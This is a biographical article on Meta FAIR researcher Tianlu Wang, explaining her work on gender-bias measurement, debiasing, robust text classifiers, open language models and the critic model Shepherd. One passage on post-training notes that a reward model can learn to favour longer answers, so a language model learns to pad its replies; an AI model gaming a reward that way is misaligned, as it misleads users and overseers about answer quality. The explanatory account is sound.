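# Tianlu Wang: from doctoral research on gender bias to evaluator models at Meta FAIR

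## Tianlu Wang's career and current role

Tianlu Wang is a computer scientist at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a research laboratory at Meta. She works on language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. She received her doctorate from the University of Virginia in 2021 with a dissertation on bias in systems that process images and text. As a student, she measured how such systems treat men and women differently. At Meta, she has helped to build models that evaluate the answers of other models. The two subjects are connected because an evaluator can also be biased, and developers who use a biased evaluator to train other models pass the bias on to them.

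Citation counts under her name are unreliable because several scientists share it. Rankless' profile *Tianlu Wang*, for example, credits one person with six papers on topic modelling (sorting texts by subject) and four on spatial neglect, a disorder in which patients stop noticing one side of the space around them. It also lists her doctoral supervisor as a co-author alongside the neuroscience researchers Céline Gillebert and Dante Mantini, and includes publications in *Langmuir* and *Kidney International*. Other scientists with the same name wrote the neuroscience, chemistry and medical papers.

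### Education and internships

Wang earned her bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in China and then went to the University of Virginia for a doctorate in computer science. Her supervisor was Vicente Ordonez, whose group worked on vision and language systems, which connect pictures with words, for instance by naming the activity in a photograph. She was the second of five authors on a 2017 study of gender bias in image recognition, which the group conducted with researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. *WIRED* and *The Times* of London covered the study that August, and in September the paper won a best long paper award at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing.

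Her internships were probably at Salesforce Research and Google, judging from two of her 2020 papers. *Double-Hard Debias*, on weakening gender associations in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), was a joint project of Ordonez's group and Salesforce Research. The other paper, on testing text classifiers, had co-authors from Google. Conference papers tend to appear six months to a year after the work, so both internships probably took place in 2019 or early 2020.

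In June 2021 she defended her dissertation, *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Vision and Language Models*, and accepted a job as a research scientist at what was then Facebook AI Research, in Menlo Park, California. The following month, her former lab, Ordonez's group, began moving to Rice University in Houston, where it is now based.

### The 2019 study of job interviews

Midway through the doctorate, Wang joined a project very different from image recognition. Hendrick (2019), in *Using Data Science to Determine Why One Job Candidate Beats Out Another*, described it for the university's news service. Two business students with similar credentials interview at a consulting firm and both feel it went well, but only one gets the job. The project was meant to find out why, and whether the firm had chosen correctly.

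Three doctoral students ran the project. Brendan Boler and Travis Elliott came from the university's Darden School of Business, and Wang was the computer scientist. Boler had worked in Darden's career centre and had seen interviews from both sides. He thought evaluators are often overconfident about their ability to pick the right people, and gave the example of Tom Brady, the American football quarterback whom professional teams passed over until the 199th pick of the draft. Ordonez advised it along with two Darden professors, Bobby Parmar and Jared Harris.

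The team set out to collect data from more than 200 students at six top business schools who had been invited to interview at major consulting firms. Participants completed surveys, including a psychological one, and the researchers filmed hour-long interviews with them in high definition. Consulting interviews usually start with rapport-building, then move to questions about the candidate's past behaviour and a "case", a complex problem for the candidate to analyse. Boler said that surprisingly little peer-reviewed research dealt with the case. The team also collected demographics and academic credentials, and tracked how the candidates fared in the real recruiting season. It planned to run text and video analysis on the data, build variables that earlier researchers did not have, and see which ones distinguished the successful candidates. Elliott also hoped to learn how recruiters could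 spot and reduce unconscious bias in their own process.

Hendrick calls the recorded sessions "interviews" without saying outright whether they were staged for the study or were the firms' own. They sound more like staged interviews, because the researchers visited the schools, reserved the rooms and paid the participants.

Boler first won a $60,000 university grant for interdisciplinary work with the help of his dissertation committee. The university's Data Science Institute then chose the project as one of six for its Presidential Fellowship in data science, and the University of Virginia's *Data Science Fellows’ Research Cracking the Code* lists all three students as fellows for 2019–20. Elliott put the total from the two programmes at nearly $200,000.

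Hendrick doesn't say who did what. Wang most likely analyzed the recordings, since the fellowship pairs data scientists with experts in other fields and she was the data scientist of the three.

The design has a problem because the record of offers reflects recruiters' decisions, which the team suspected of bias. A model that learned to predict offers from the films would pick up the recruiters' prejudices along with their good judgement, and its accuracy would look excellent. Showing that a firm chose wrongly requires a separate measure, such as how well the people it hired (and ideally those it turned away) did in their jobs some years later, but Hendrick mentions none.

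In May 2019 the team had nearly finished collecting data but had not started analyzing it. The team does not seem to have published results under the project's title, so the project is some evidence of Wang's interests but, so far, not evidence about hiring.

Wang, then a doctoral student, described her research to Hendrick as "leveraging computing power to analyze large data sets of text and images", and said that she was also interested in "topics concerning fairness and accountability like reducing bias in machine learning applications". A month earlier she had given a talk at the TomTom Applied Machine Learning Conference. Her remarks to Hendrick did not cover catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it, and her research topics do not show what she thinks about either. Neither do the statements of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who shares her surname and warned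 in November 2026 that superintelligence could disempower or extinguish humanity.

### Research scientist at Meta

Wang's laboratory, FAIR, was founded in 2013. Facebook renamed itself Meta a few months after she joined, and FAIR now stands for Fundamental AI Research. She first worked there on the robustness of text classifiers and on open language models. In 2023 she co-authored the paper on Shepherd, a model that writes critiques of other models' answers, with Asli Celikyilmaz as senior author. From 2024 her main co-authors on evaluator models were Jason Weston and Xian Li.

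*JudgePanel* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator project by another team, cites several of those later papers. The papers' author lists give some idea of Wang's standing. She is the first of ten authors on *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), with Weston and Li in the last two places. She is the second of seven on *J1* (2025), which trains evaluators by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the last of five, after Weston, on *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation* (2025). In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Laboratories don't follow this convention strictly, so her last place on one paper only hints at a more senior role.

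Her most recent available profile, stored in May 2026, lists FAIR as her employer and post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a language model answers, as her field. FAIR is now one of four groups within Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in Meta's entire AI organisation in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). According to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, FAIR does the longer-term research, while the other groups handle Meta's newest models, its products and its infrastructure.

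The reorganisation led to about 600 job cuts in AI, which Meta announced in October 2025. CTech's *Meta lays off 600 in AI shakeup* listed FAIR among the affected units, along with the product and infrastructure teams. Wang's profile dates from seven months after the cuts, so she appears to have kept her post, provided the profile was up to date.

### What post-training works on

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples, called training data. For an image classifier, the examples might be photographs with labels such as "cooking". If most of the cooks in the photographs are women, the model can learn that pattern as easily as it learns what a stove looks like. A language model trains on an enormous body of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and its numbers change slightly after each error. The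 resulting model can continue any passage plausibly but is not yet good at answering questions. The next stage, post-training, relies largely on preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same request with a label saying which is better. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a contract and only answer B includes the termination clause, an annotator marks B as better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use a limited set of them to train a reward model, which can score any answer, including ones no person has seen. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

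In the most common version the reward model learns from the difference between two scores. If it gives A the score *r*(A) and B the score *r*(B), the formula for the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))).

If the two answers have equal scores, B has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and if B leads by two points, the chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that annotators chose are the probable winners. The formula doesn't account for why the annotators chose them. If they tended to pick the longer answer because it looked more thorough, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

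## Gender bias in image recognition and word embeddings

Wang's doctoral papers were about unwanted patterns that models learn from photographs and text, much as a reward model can learn to score long answers too highly. She wrote most of them with her supervisor Ordonez, fellow doctoral student Jieyu Zhao, professor Kai-Wei Chang, and Mark Yatskar, who was then at the University of Washington. Zhao and Chang were at Virginia for the first paper and had moved to the University of California, Los Angeles by the following year.

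### Bias amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, which won the EMNLP award, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) asked whether an image-recognition model only copies the gender imbalance in its training photographs or makes it worse. They used two collections of photographs. In imSitu, each photograph is labelled with an activity and the roles in it, such as who is cooking and with what, and the team kept 212 activities that people perform. In COCO, which shows everyday scenes, the labels are objects. The team kept 66 of these and took people's gender from the captions. Both collections record gender only as "man" or "woman", as annotators perceived it.

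The bias score of an activity or object *o* toward a gender *g* is a simple share:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images in which *o* appears with gender *g*. Men do the cooking in 33% of imSitu's cooking images, so the score of cooking toward women is 0.67. The trained model put a man in only 16% of the cooking images in a new set. The score toward women rose to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17. (The abstract gives 33% and 68% for the same example. Those look like gaps between the sexes in percentage points, 67 minus 33 and 84 minus 16.)

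For the model as a whole, the paper averages these differences:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_o [ b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g) ], over pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/|G|

The starred score is computed from the training data and the unstarred score from the model's predictions. |O| is the number of activities or objects and |G| the number of genders, so with two genders, only the one in more than half of the images for an activity or object counts. On development images, which are set aside for tuning, the average increase from the training score to the prediction score was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. The increase was larger where the training data were already lopsided. Men made up 40% of the people "serving" in the training images and 12% in the predictions.

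A model can produce such numbers by guessing the more common gender whenever it can't tell, which gets more answers right. If it can tell in half of the cooking photographs and guesses "woman" in the rest, it will report men in about 16% of all the cooking photographs, which happens to match the real model's figure. The real model also scored activity and gender together, so a learned link between "cooking" and "woman" could outweigh weak evidence in the image.

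To reduce the amplification, the team changed how the trained model picks its answers, without retraining it. For each activity, they set a "corpus-level constraint" that required the share of men across all predictions to stay within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. For cooking, the allowed range was 28% to 38%. Because the share depends on every image, enforcing the limits exactly would require choosing the labels of thousands of images jointly.

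Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique in optimisation, gets around this by turning each limit into a penalty. The program looks for the labels that maximise

Σ_i f(y_i) − Σ_j λ_j v_j

where f(y_i) is the model's score for the labels of image *i*, v_j is the amount by which all the labels together break limit *j*, and λ_j is the size of the penalty. Once the ratio in each limit is multiplied out, v_j is a sum over images, so the program can again label one image at a time. It proceeds in rounds:

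1. All penalties start at zero, and the program labels every image as usual.
2. It counts the shares and changes each penalty to max(0, λ_j + 0.1 v_j), which raises the penalty wherever the labels break a limit.
3. It labels the images again with the new penalties in the scores, and repeats until the labels meet every limit or 100 rounds have passed.

If the model predicts too few men cooking, the procedure slightly lowers the score for "woman cooking" in each round, and the images on which the model was nearly undecided switch to "man cooking" first. The procedure does not use the true labels of the new images and relies on the assumption that they have the same gender shares as the training data.

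| Test images | Activities (imSitu) | Objects (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Limits broken | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |
| Recognition performance | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss in performance. But many limits were still violated. For cooking, for example, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 28% limit.

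*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey that credits the 2017 paper with the term "bias amplification", points out that removing amplification only brings a model back to the bias of its training set. If women appear in two-thirds of the training set's cooking scenes, a model that identifies the cook as a woman two-thirds of the time would still meet the 2017 paper's goal.

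### Objections to the measure

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Angelina Wang of Princeton (not Tianlu Wang) and Russakovsky re-examined the predictions that the 2017 team had released and found that the measure can get the sign of a bias wrong. The error comes from the measure's cut-off at one half. Men appear in 56% of the COCO images with an oven, so the measure treats ovens as a male object. But men appear in 71% of all the images, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated that link by predicting even fewer men near ovens, and the measure recorded this as a *fall* in bias of 0.10.

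The measure also mixes two kinds of error. The share of men among images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Either the model was predicting keyboards too often in images of men, or it was predicting men too often in images with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by comparing the predictions with the true labels. The model predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of images of men, below the true rate of 0.32%, but it predicted a man in 78% of images with keyboards, above the true rate of 70%. The amplification came from the gender predictions, which a system can leave out if it doesn't need them. Their replacement measure gives a separate number for each direction and compares each pair with chance instead of with one half.

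Their strongest evidence against the 2017 correction uses the old measure of amplification. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the COCO images, when the true figure was 71.2%. They adjusted the score threshold for predicting "man" until the totals matched, and amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraints had reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the amplification the 2017 paper measured on COCO therefore probably came from a general tendency to overpredict "man" rather than from dozens of separate stereotypes about keyboards and snowboards. This check covered COCO, and the amplification in imSitu may have another cause.

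Any measure of bias amplification, including Wang and Russakovsky's, treats the training data as correct. That is reasonable for recognizing ovens in images, but a bad idea for predicting crime, where the records reflect whom the police arrested. Wang and Russakovsky computed their measure for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found almost no amplification between two racial groups, even though the tool's rate of false alarms differed widely between them.

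### Leakage, and why balanced data did not help

An obvious remedy for lopsided data is to collect equal numbers of men and women for every label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, this time with Tianlu Wang as first author and the same four co-authors. Most of their models predicted only objects or activities, not gender, so the researchers could not detect bias by counting predicted men and women and instead used what they called leakage.

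Leakage is the accuracy with which a second program, the attacker, guesses the gender of the person in a photograph without seeing the photograph. It sees only the labels. In COCO, images with plates contain more women, so "plate" is a clue. For a dataset *D* with labels Y_i and genders g_i, the leakage of an attacker *f* is

λ_D = (1/|D|) Σ_i 1[f(Y_i) = g_i]

where the bracket counts 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The attackers trained and were tested on equal numbers of men and women, so a blind guess scores 50%. Dataset leakage uses the true labels. Model leakage uses the model's outputs.

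Comparing model leakage directly with dataset leakage would be unfair because the model's mistakes obscure clues to gender. The team therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds. Bias amplification is model leakage minus dataset leakage at the same F1. For COCO, the attacker guessed gender correctly 70.5% of the time from the model's outputs and 60.5% of the time from the altered true labels, an amplification of about 10 points. For imSitu, the amplification was about 20 points.

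Next, the team discarded images until each label had nearly equal numbers of men and women. An attacker predicting gender from the true labels in the balanced data was right 53% of the time for COCO and 54% for imSitu, little better than chance. When it used the outputs of models trained on those data, it was still right 63% and 75% of the time. Amplification hardly changed, and the models performed worse because they had fewer training images.

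Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is unlabelled features of the images. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. The model can learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, the model will then report cooking for women too often. COCO labels 80 kinds of object, and researchers can't balance a dataset for features that aren't labelled.

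The amplification figures may be inflated because the attacker on the model's side received a raw score for every label, while the attacker on the dataset's side received only yes or no. Raw scores carry more information, which may explain some of the gap. Comparisons between models don't have this problem.

Their own remedy was adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. A "critic" tries to predict gender from the recognition model's internal representation, the numbers it computes between the image and the answer. The critic learns to reduce its own error L_c. The recognition model learns to reduce

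L_task − λ L_c

so it gains by naming objects correctly and also by making the critic fail, with λ setting the balance between the two. (This λ is a weight and has nothing to do with leakage.) The critic gets a head start, because a critic that can't yet recognise gender gives the model no useful signal about what to remove.

| Training | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
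|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Balanced data | 10.37 | 42.89 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Original data with critic | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| Balanced data with critic | 2.51 | 38.98 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

On the original data, the critic cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by two-thirds on imSitu, while lowering F1 by one or two points. Blacking out every person in the COCO images, which requires knowing their exact outlines, left more amplification (5.96) than the critic did and lowered F1 by five points. When the team applied the critic to the image itself to see what it removed, it hid faces and clothing in some pictures and whole people in others.

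They also tried the corpus-level constraints from 2017 on a COCO model that did predict gender. By the leakage measure, the constraints did not reduce amplification, which went from 12.85 to 13.15, while the critic brought it down to 4.81. This makes sense because the constraints adjust how often the final answer is "man" but don't change the model's internal representation. Adversarial training is also limited, because it removes only what the critic can find. The paper calls its leakage figures a lower bound because a better attacker might find more.

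*DPA* (2024) combines the two lines of work. It uses attackers, as the leakage paper did, and measures each direction of bias amplification separately, following Wang and Russakovsky.

### Gender in language

Zhao also led two papers on text with Wang as second author. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a program has to work out who "he" is, and it should do equally well if the word is "she". Three programs scored an average of 21.1 F1 points lower when the right answer went against the stereotype. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text, along with less biased word lists or embeddings, nearly closed the gap for the two programs that could be retrained. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reported a gap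 of 29.6 points on the harder sentences with ELMo, a system that represents a word with different numbers in each sentence. Adding gender-swapped training text reduced that gap to 1.0 points.

Older word embeddings give each word one fixed point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same direction as subtracting "she" from "he", and words such as "programmer" and "homemaker" lie toward opposite ends of it. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method known as Hard Debias, which combines ten such pairs into one gender direction *b* of length one. It then removes that direction from every word that should be neutral by replacing *w* with *w* − (*w*·*b*)*b*, so that "nurse", for example, is no closer to "she" than to "he".

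Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that Hard Debias hides the bias. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because those words have moved with it. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings and had a program split them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched gender with 99.9% accuracy before Hard Debias and 92.5% after. A program that sorts résumés could still pick up gender from such clusters even if it never sees the word "she".

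In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), first author Tianlu Wang, Lin and colleagues accepted the criticism and proposed a cause. Embeddings also encode word frequency, so rare words gather in one region and frequent words in another. If "boy" is more frequent than "girl", the difference between their vectors reflects both gender and frequency, and Hard Debias subtracts a slightly wrong direction. To check this, the team trained embeddings twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences containing "boy". The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its direction shifted relative to the other pairs.

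The method removes a suspected frequency direction before the gender direction:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each word.
2. Find the principal components, the directions along which the words vary most.
3. Remove one component, apply Hard Debias, and run Gonen and Goldberg's sorting test on the 1,000 most gendered words. Repeat for each of the leading components.
4. Keep the component whose removal makes the sorting least accurate, remove it from all words, and apply Hard Debias to the result.

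For GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, step 4 picked the second component. The sorting test on 1,000 words then gave 55.5%, close to chance, compared with 62.1% for Hard Debias alone and 100% for the original embeddings. But step 4 picks the component that does best on this same test, so a good score is partly a result of that selection. No step checks that the component encodes word frequency.

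WinoBias gives better evidence because it wasn't used to make the choice. With the original embeddings, a coreference program had a gap of 29.0 points on the harder sentences. Hard Debias reduced it to 19.7 and Double-Hard Debias to 7.7, with no real loss on ordinary text. Accuracy on word analogies was 70.4% after Double-Hard Debias, against 70.8% before. However, the association of male names with career words and female names with family words weakened only slightly, from an effect size of 1.81 to 1.53, against 1.55 after Hard Debias. The method addresses part of Gonen and Goldberg's objection, but it doesn't produce neutral embeddings.

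### Where the questions stand

Few developers now build on GloVe or ELMo, and the gaps above describe programs that are years out of date, but bias remains hard to measure. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third tested only a model's internal representations, whose link to actual harm is doubtful. *Double-Hard Debias* included only one practical task. Orgad and Belinkov also showed that changing the test set can easily reverse a result. They measured how a classifier's precision at guessing occupations from biographies differed between men and women, and compared the gap with the share of women in each occupation. For the same classifier, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the method, after they balanced the test set by gender.

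In image captioning, fixing one bias can worsen another. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, report that earlier methods made models give more weight to the person in the image, which reduced gender errors but produced more stereotyped words in the rest of the caption. Wang and Russakovsky had seen the same effect in 2021, when one such model identified a woman's gender correctly but described her as wearing a bikini when she wasn't. In *Societal Bias in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) report that there is no agreed measure of bias in captions and argue that a measure should consider the whole caption, not only the gendered word.

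The unlabelled clues that undermined balanced datasets also distort tests for gender bias. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of people, asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often the models answered yes for men and for women. They then blacked out a tenth of the objects or slightly blurred the background, which did not affect how people perceived gender. The bias scores changed by as much as 175%. Some of the percentages look large because the original scores were small, but a score that can more than double when the background is blurred is a poor guide to how a model treats women. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test free of such clues. They recommend that researchers publish, with each bias score, how much it changes when the objects, colours or background change.

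## Robust text classifiers, open language models and the critic model Shepherd

Irrelevant clues also mislead models that read text. A program that classifies product reviews as positive or negative may rely on the kind of product as well as the reviewer's opinion. At the end of her doctorate, Wang led two papers on robustness, a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when irrelevant details change.

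### Rewriting reviews to fool a classifier

Programs that attacked text classifiers mostly swapped words for near-synonyms, often clumsily. One turned "A skier gets some air near a mountain" into "A skier gets some airplane near a mountain". *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rewrote whole reviews instead. Tianlu Wang, the first of eight authors, did the work as an intern at Google, where the second author, Xuezhi Wang, was a researcher.

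CAT-Gen changes an attribute that should not affect the label, in this case the product category. The program first learns to copy Amazon reviews. A separate classifier that recognises product categories then scores its output, and training adjusts the program until it can make a review of one product read like a review of another. Finally, the program rewrites each review for every other category and keeps the version on which the sentiment classifier does worst.

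In one case, a positive review that began "amazing knife" became a phone review that began "amazing case", and the classifier's answer changed to negative. The original contained "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife", which became "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The added word "problem" is some reason to classify the rewrite as negative. The team assumed that every rewrite kept the sentiment of the original, but this example suggests that some did not.

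The team collected rewrites that had fooled the classifier. After retraining on the original reviews alone, the classifier labelled 49.3% of these rewrites correctly. Adding other CAT-Gen rewrites to the training data raised this to 92.5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. Accuracy against two synonym-swapping attacks changed by less than a percentage point, so the gain was specific to CAT-Gen's own attacks. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes the same pattern in similar methods and examines whether they help against attacks written by people. Some of the gain may not reflect robustness, because every rewrite in the test had fooled the same classifier. The retrained classifier could have learned to recognise CAT-Gen's style and reverse its usual answer.

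### Finding shortcut words

CAT-Gen needs someone to name the irrelevant attribute in advance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to find such weaknesses automatically. If most training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, a classifier can learn to treat his name as praise. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The search for such words has three steps:

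1. Find the influential words. The classifiers were built on BERT, a language model that computes attention scores, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a sentence. The program averages these scores for each word and marks down rare words, which can score highly by accident.
2. Compare two datasets. "Great" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" matters only for films. The program puts the scores from each dataset on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one set from the other. The words with the largest differences become suspects.
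3. Swap in synonyms. "Delicious" is a suspect after step 2, although it is a perfectly good sign of a happy diner. The program therefore replaces each suspect with words of similar meaning and drops it from the list if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. "Bread" stayed on the list: when "loaf" replaced it in a complaint about bread going mouldy, the answer flipped from negative to positive.

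Crowd workers then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment. For film reviews, the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words was 2% after step 1, 4% after step 2 and 32% after step 3. For restaurant reviews, it rose from 18% to 56%. For kitchen products, where many of the shortcuts were brand names such as Cuisinart, it reached 100% at step 2. Because about two-thirds of the words on the final film list were not true shortcuts, a person has to check the output. In the next experiments, the team masked only words that annotators had confirmed.

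Masking the shortcuts during training slightly improved accuracy on kinds of reviews the classifiers hadn't been trained on. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews got 72.8% of film reviews right, up from 71.5%. One trained on electronics reviews gained about one percentage point on film reviews, and accuracy on the other four pairings of training and test reviews changed by less than half a point.

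The team also tested a classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage models to rely on gender. The search put 9 of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", among its top 50. Masking shortcuts in training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% on women's biographies, but only from 94.0% to 93.3% on men's. If the test biographies were skewed in the same way, which seems likely, part of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut.

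*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) presents a method that limits how far training can move a language model from its original state, rather than masking words.

### Open language models at Meta

Wang's first projects at Meta had far more authors. She was the fourth of 21 on *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov et al., 2021), which introduced XGLM, a family of four models trained on text in 30 languages and released with their code and a new test set. The largest had 7.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With 32 sample translations in its prompt, it beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 of similar size in 171 of 182 translation directions. The tradeoff was weaker performance in English, where it scored 10.9% lower on average across eight tasks when given no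 examples.

An appendix covers gender bias, the subject of Wang's doctorate. The models detected hate speech with accuracy only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. They were better at identifying a person's occupation from a biography without names or pronouns. In English, XGLM's accuracy differed between men and women by 2.8 points on average, compared with 3.5 for GPT-3, but in French GPT-3 had the smaller gap. Wang probably worked on this part, since the Spanish and French biographies came from a project led by her former co-author Jieyu Zhao, and Wang did the same kind of evaluation for Meta's next set of models.

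Those models were OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3. Outsiders could pay to use GPT-3 but could not inspect its parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) released models with up to 66 billion parameters, along with the training code and a logbook of the crashes and restarts during training. Researchers could request the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, under a non-commercial licence. Wang was 18th of 19 authors, but most of the list is alphabetical, so her position is little indication of how much she contributed. The paper's list of contributions credits her, Punit Singh Koura and Stephen Roller with "Responsible AI Evaluations".

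In the team's tests, OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM to continue a prompt with toxic text. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, it favoured the stereotype 69.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, the two models scored about the same. OPT was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, and the team suspected that unmoderated social media discussions in its training data explained both this skill and its toxicity. The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because the team could test that model only through OpenAI's paid service, which may have added safety controls. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

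OPT also gave researchers a model whose training data they could study. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) investigated which training texts teach a model to learn from examples in its prompt. Wang was the last of six authors, and the first author, Xiaochuang Han, was an intern. The team searched 2.5 million passages and selected fewer than 2,000 that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on such examples. A little extra training on these passages raised accuracy at spotting spam messages to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% for random passages, though the selected passages gave better results than random ones on only four of the six tasks used to choose them. The selected passages contained more rare words, and their earlier text helped less than usual in predicting what came next, but they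 were no closer in subject to the tasks.

### Shepherd

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write critiques of answers. Reward models give an answer only a numerical score, from which a writer can't learn what to fix. The team built the 7-billion-parameter model by further training Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 8,000 critiques. Tianlu Wang and Ping Yu were joint first authors of the ten-author paper, and Celikyilmaz and Maryam Fazel-Zarandi directed the project.

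Most of these came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 sections of Reddit, such as AskHistorians. The team treated a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. Many replies are jokes or new questions, so the team looked for phrases such as "wrong" or "you're right", and for replies that had led the author to edit the answer. It used votes as a rough check on accuracy. It kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if the reply's score was above 2 and higher than the answer's. For replies that mostly agreed, it dropped cases in which both answer and reply had low scores. It also kept only one critique per post and removed offensive comments and anything with links or images. Some informal language remained after this filtering, including a critique that ends by asking someone to kill Internet Explorer.

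The other 1,317 critiques came from annotators at a contractor, which quoted $8 per critique. The annotators saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, usually from a language model, and explained what was wrong with the candidate. The questions covered arithmetic, logic, common sense and summarising. The team discarded cases in which annotators found an error in the supposedly correct answer or thought the question too complex. It also dropped comments about redundancy and about inconsistency with the question's context because it found them unhelpful.

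A typical test question asked for great investments with no risk, and the answer recommended shares, mutual funds, bonds and property. Shepherd's critique pointed out that all of these involve risk and suggested certificates of deposit, government bonds or money market funds instead. ChatGPT also caught the error. Alpaca, a Stanford model the same size as Shepherd, praised the answer as well structured.

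The team had both GPT-4 and people compare critiques of 352 answers. Besides Alpaca and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), the comparison included SelFee, another 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had trained on 178,000 examples to give feedback on its own answers.

| Shepherd's win rate against | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87% | 75% |
| SelFee | 53% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 56% | 50% |

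(The 75% is the average of the paper's seven test sets. The paper itself prints 72.4%, which doesn't match them.)

A tie with ChatGPT was a good result for such a small model. With 352 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about five points either way, so Shepherd's 53% win rate against SelFee, as judged by GPT-4, could also be a tie. Shepherd did best on recent Reddit questions, where people preferred it to ChatGPT 66% of the time. Neither model could have seen those questions in training, but Shepherd was trained on Reddit replies, which may have given it an advantage in style.

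GPT-4's evaluations were inconsistent. When it rated each critique separately from 1 to 7, ChatGPT came first with 6.25 and Shepherd fell to 5.37, behind SelFee. Wang and colleagues trusted the direct comparisons more because those agreed better with human judgements. But the instructions also differed. For the ratings, GPT-4 was told to check whether the critique judged the answer correctly, and a critique that didn't could score at most 3. For the comparisons, it only had to choose the critique that pointed out key errors or made constructive suggestions. The comparison instructions favour a critic like Shepherd, which, according to the human raters, made more very helpful suggestions than ChatGPT but also misjudged more answers. The team had also used GPT-4 to choose the final version of Shepherd, which may have biased the results further in its favour.

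The human ratings don't show whether ChatGPT or Shepherd is better, because at least one set of the paper's numbers must be wrong. The printed averages put ChatGPT ahead, 4.59 to 4.41, but the scores for the seven test sets average 4.31 for ChatGPT and 4.55 for Shepherd.

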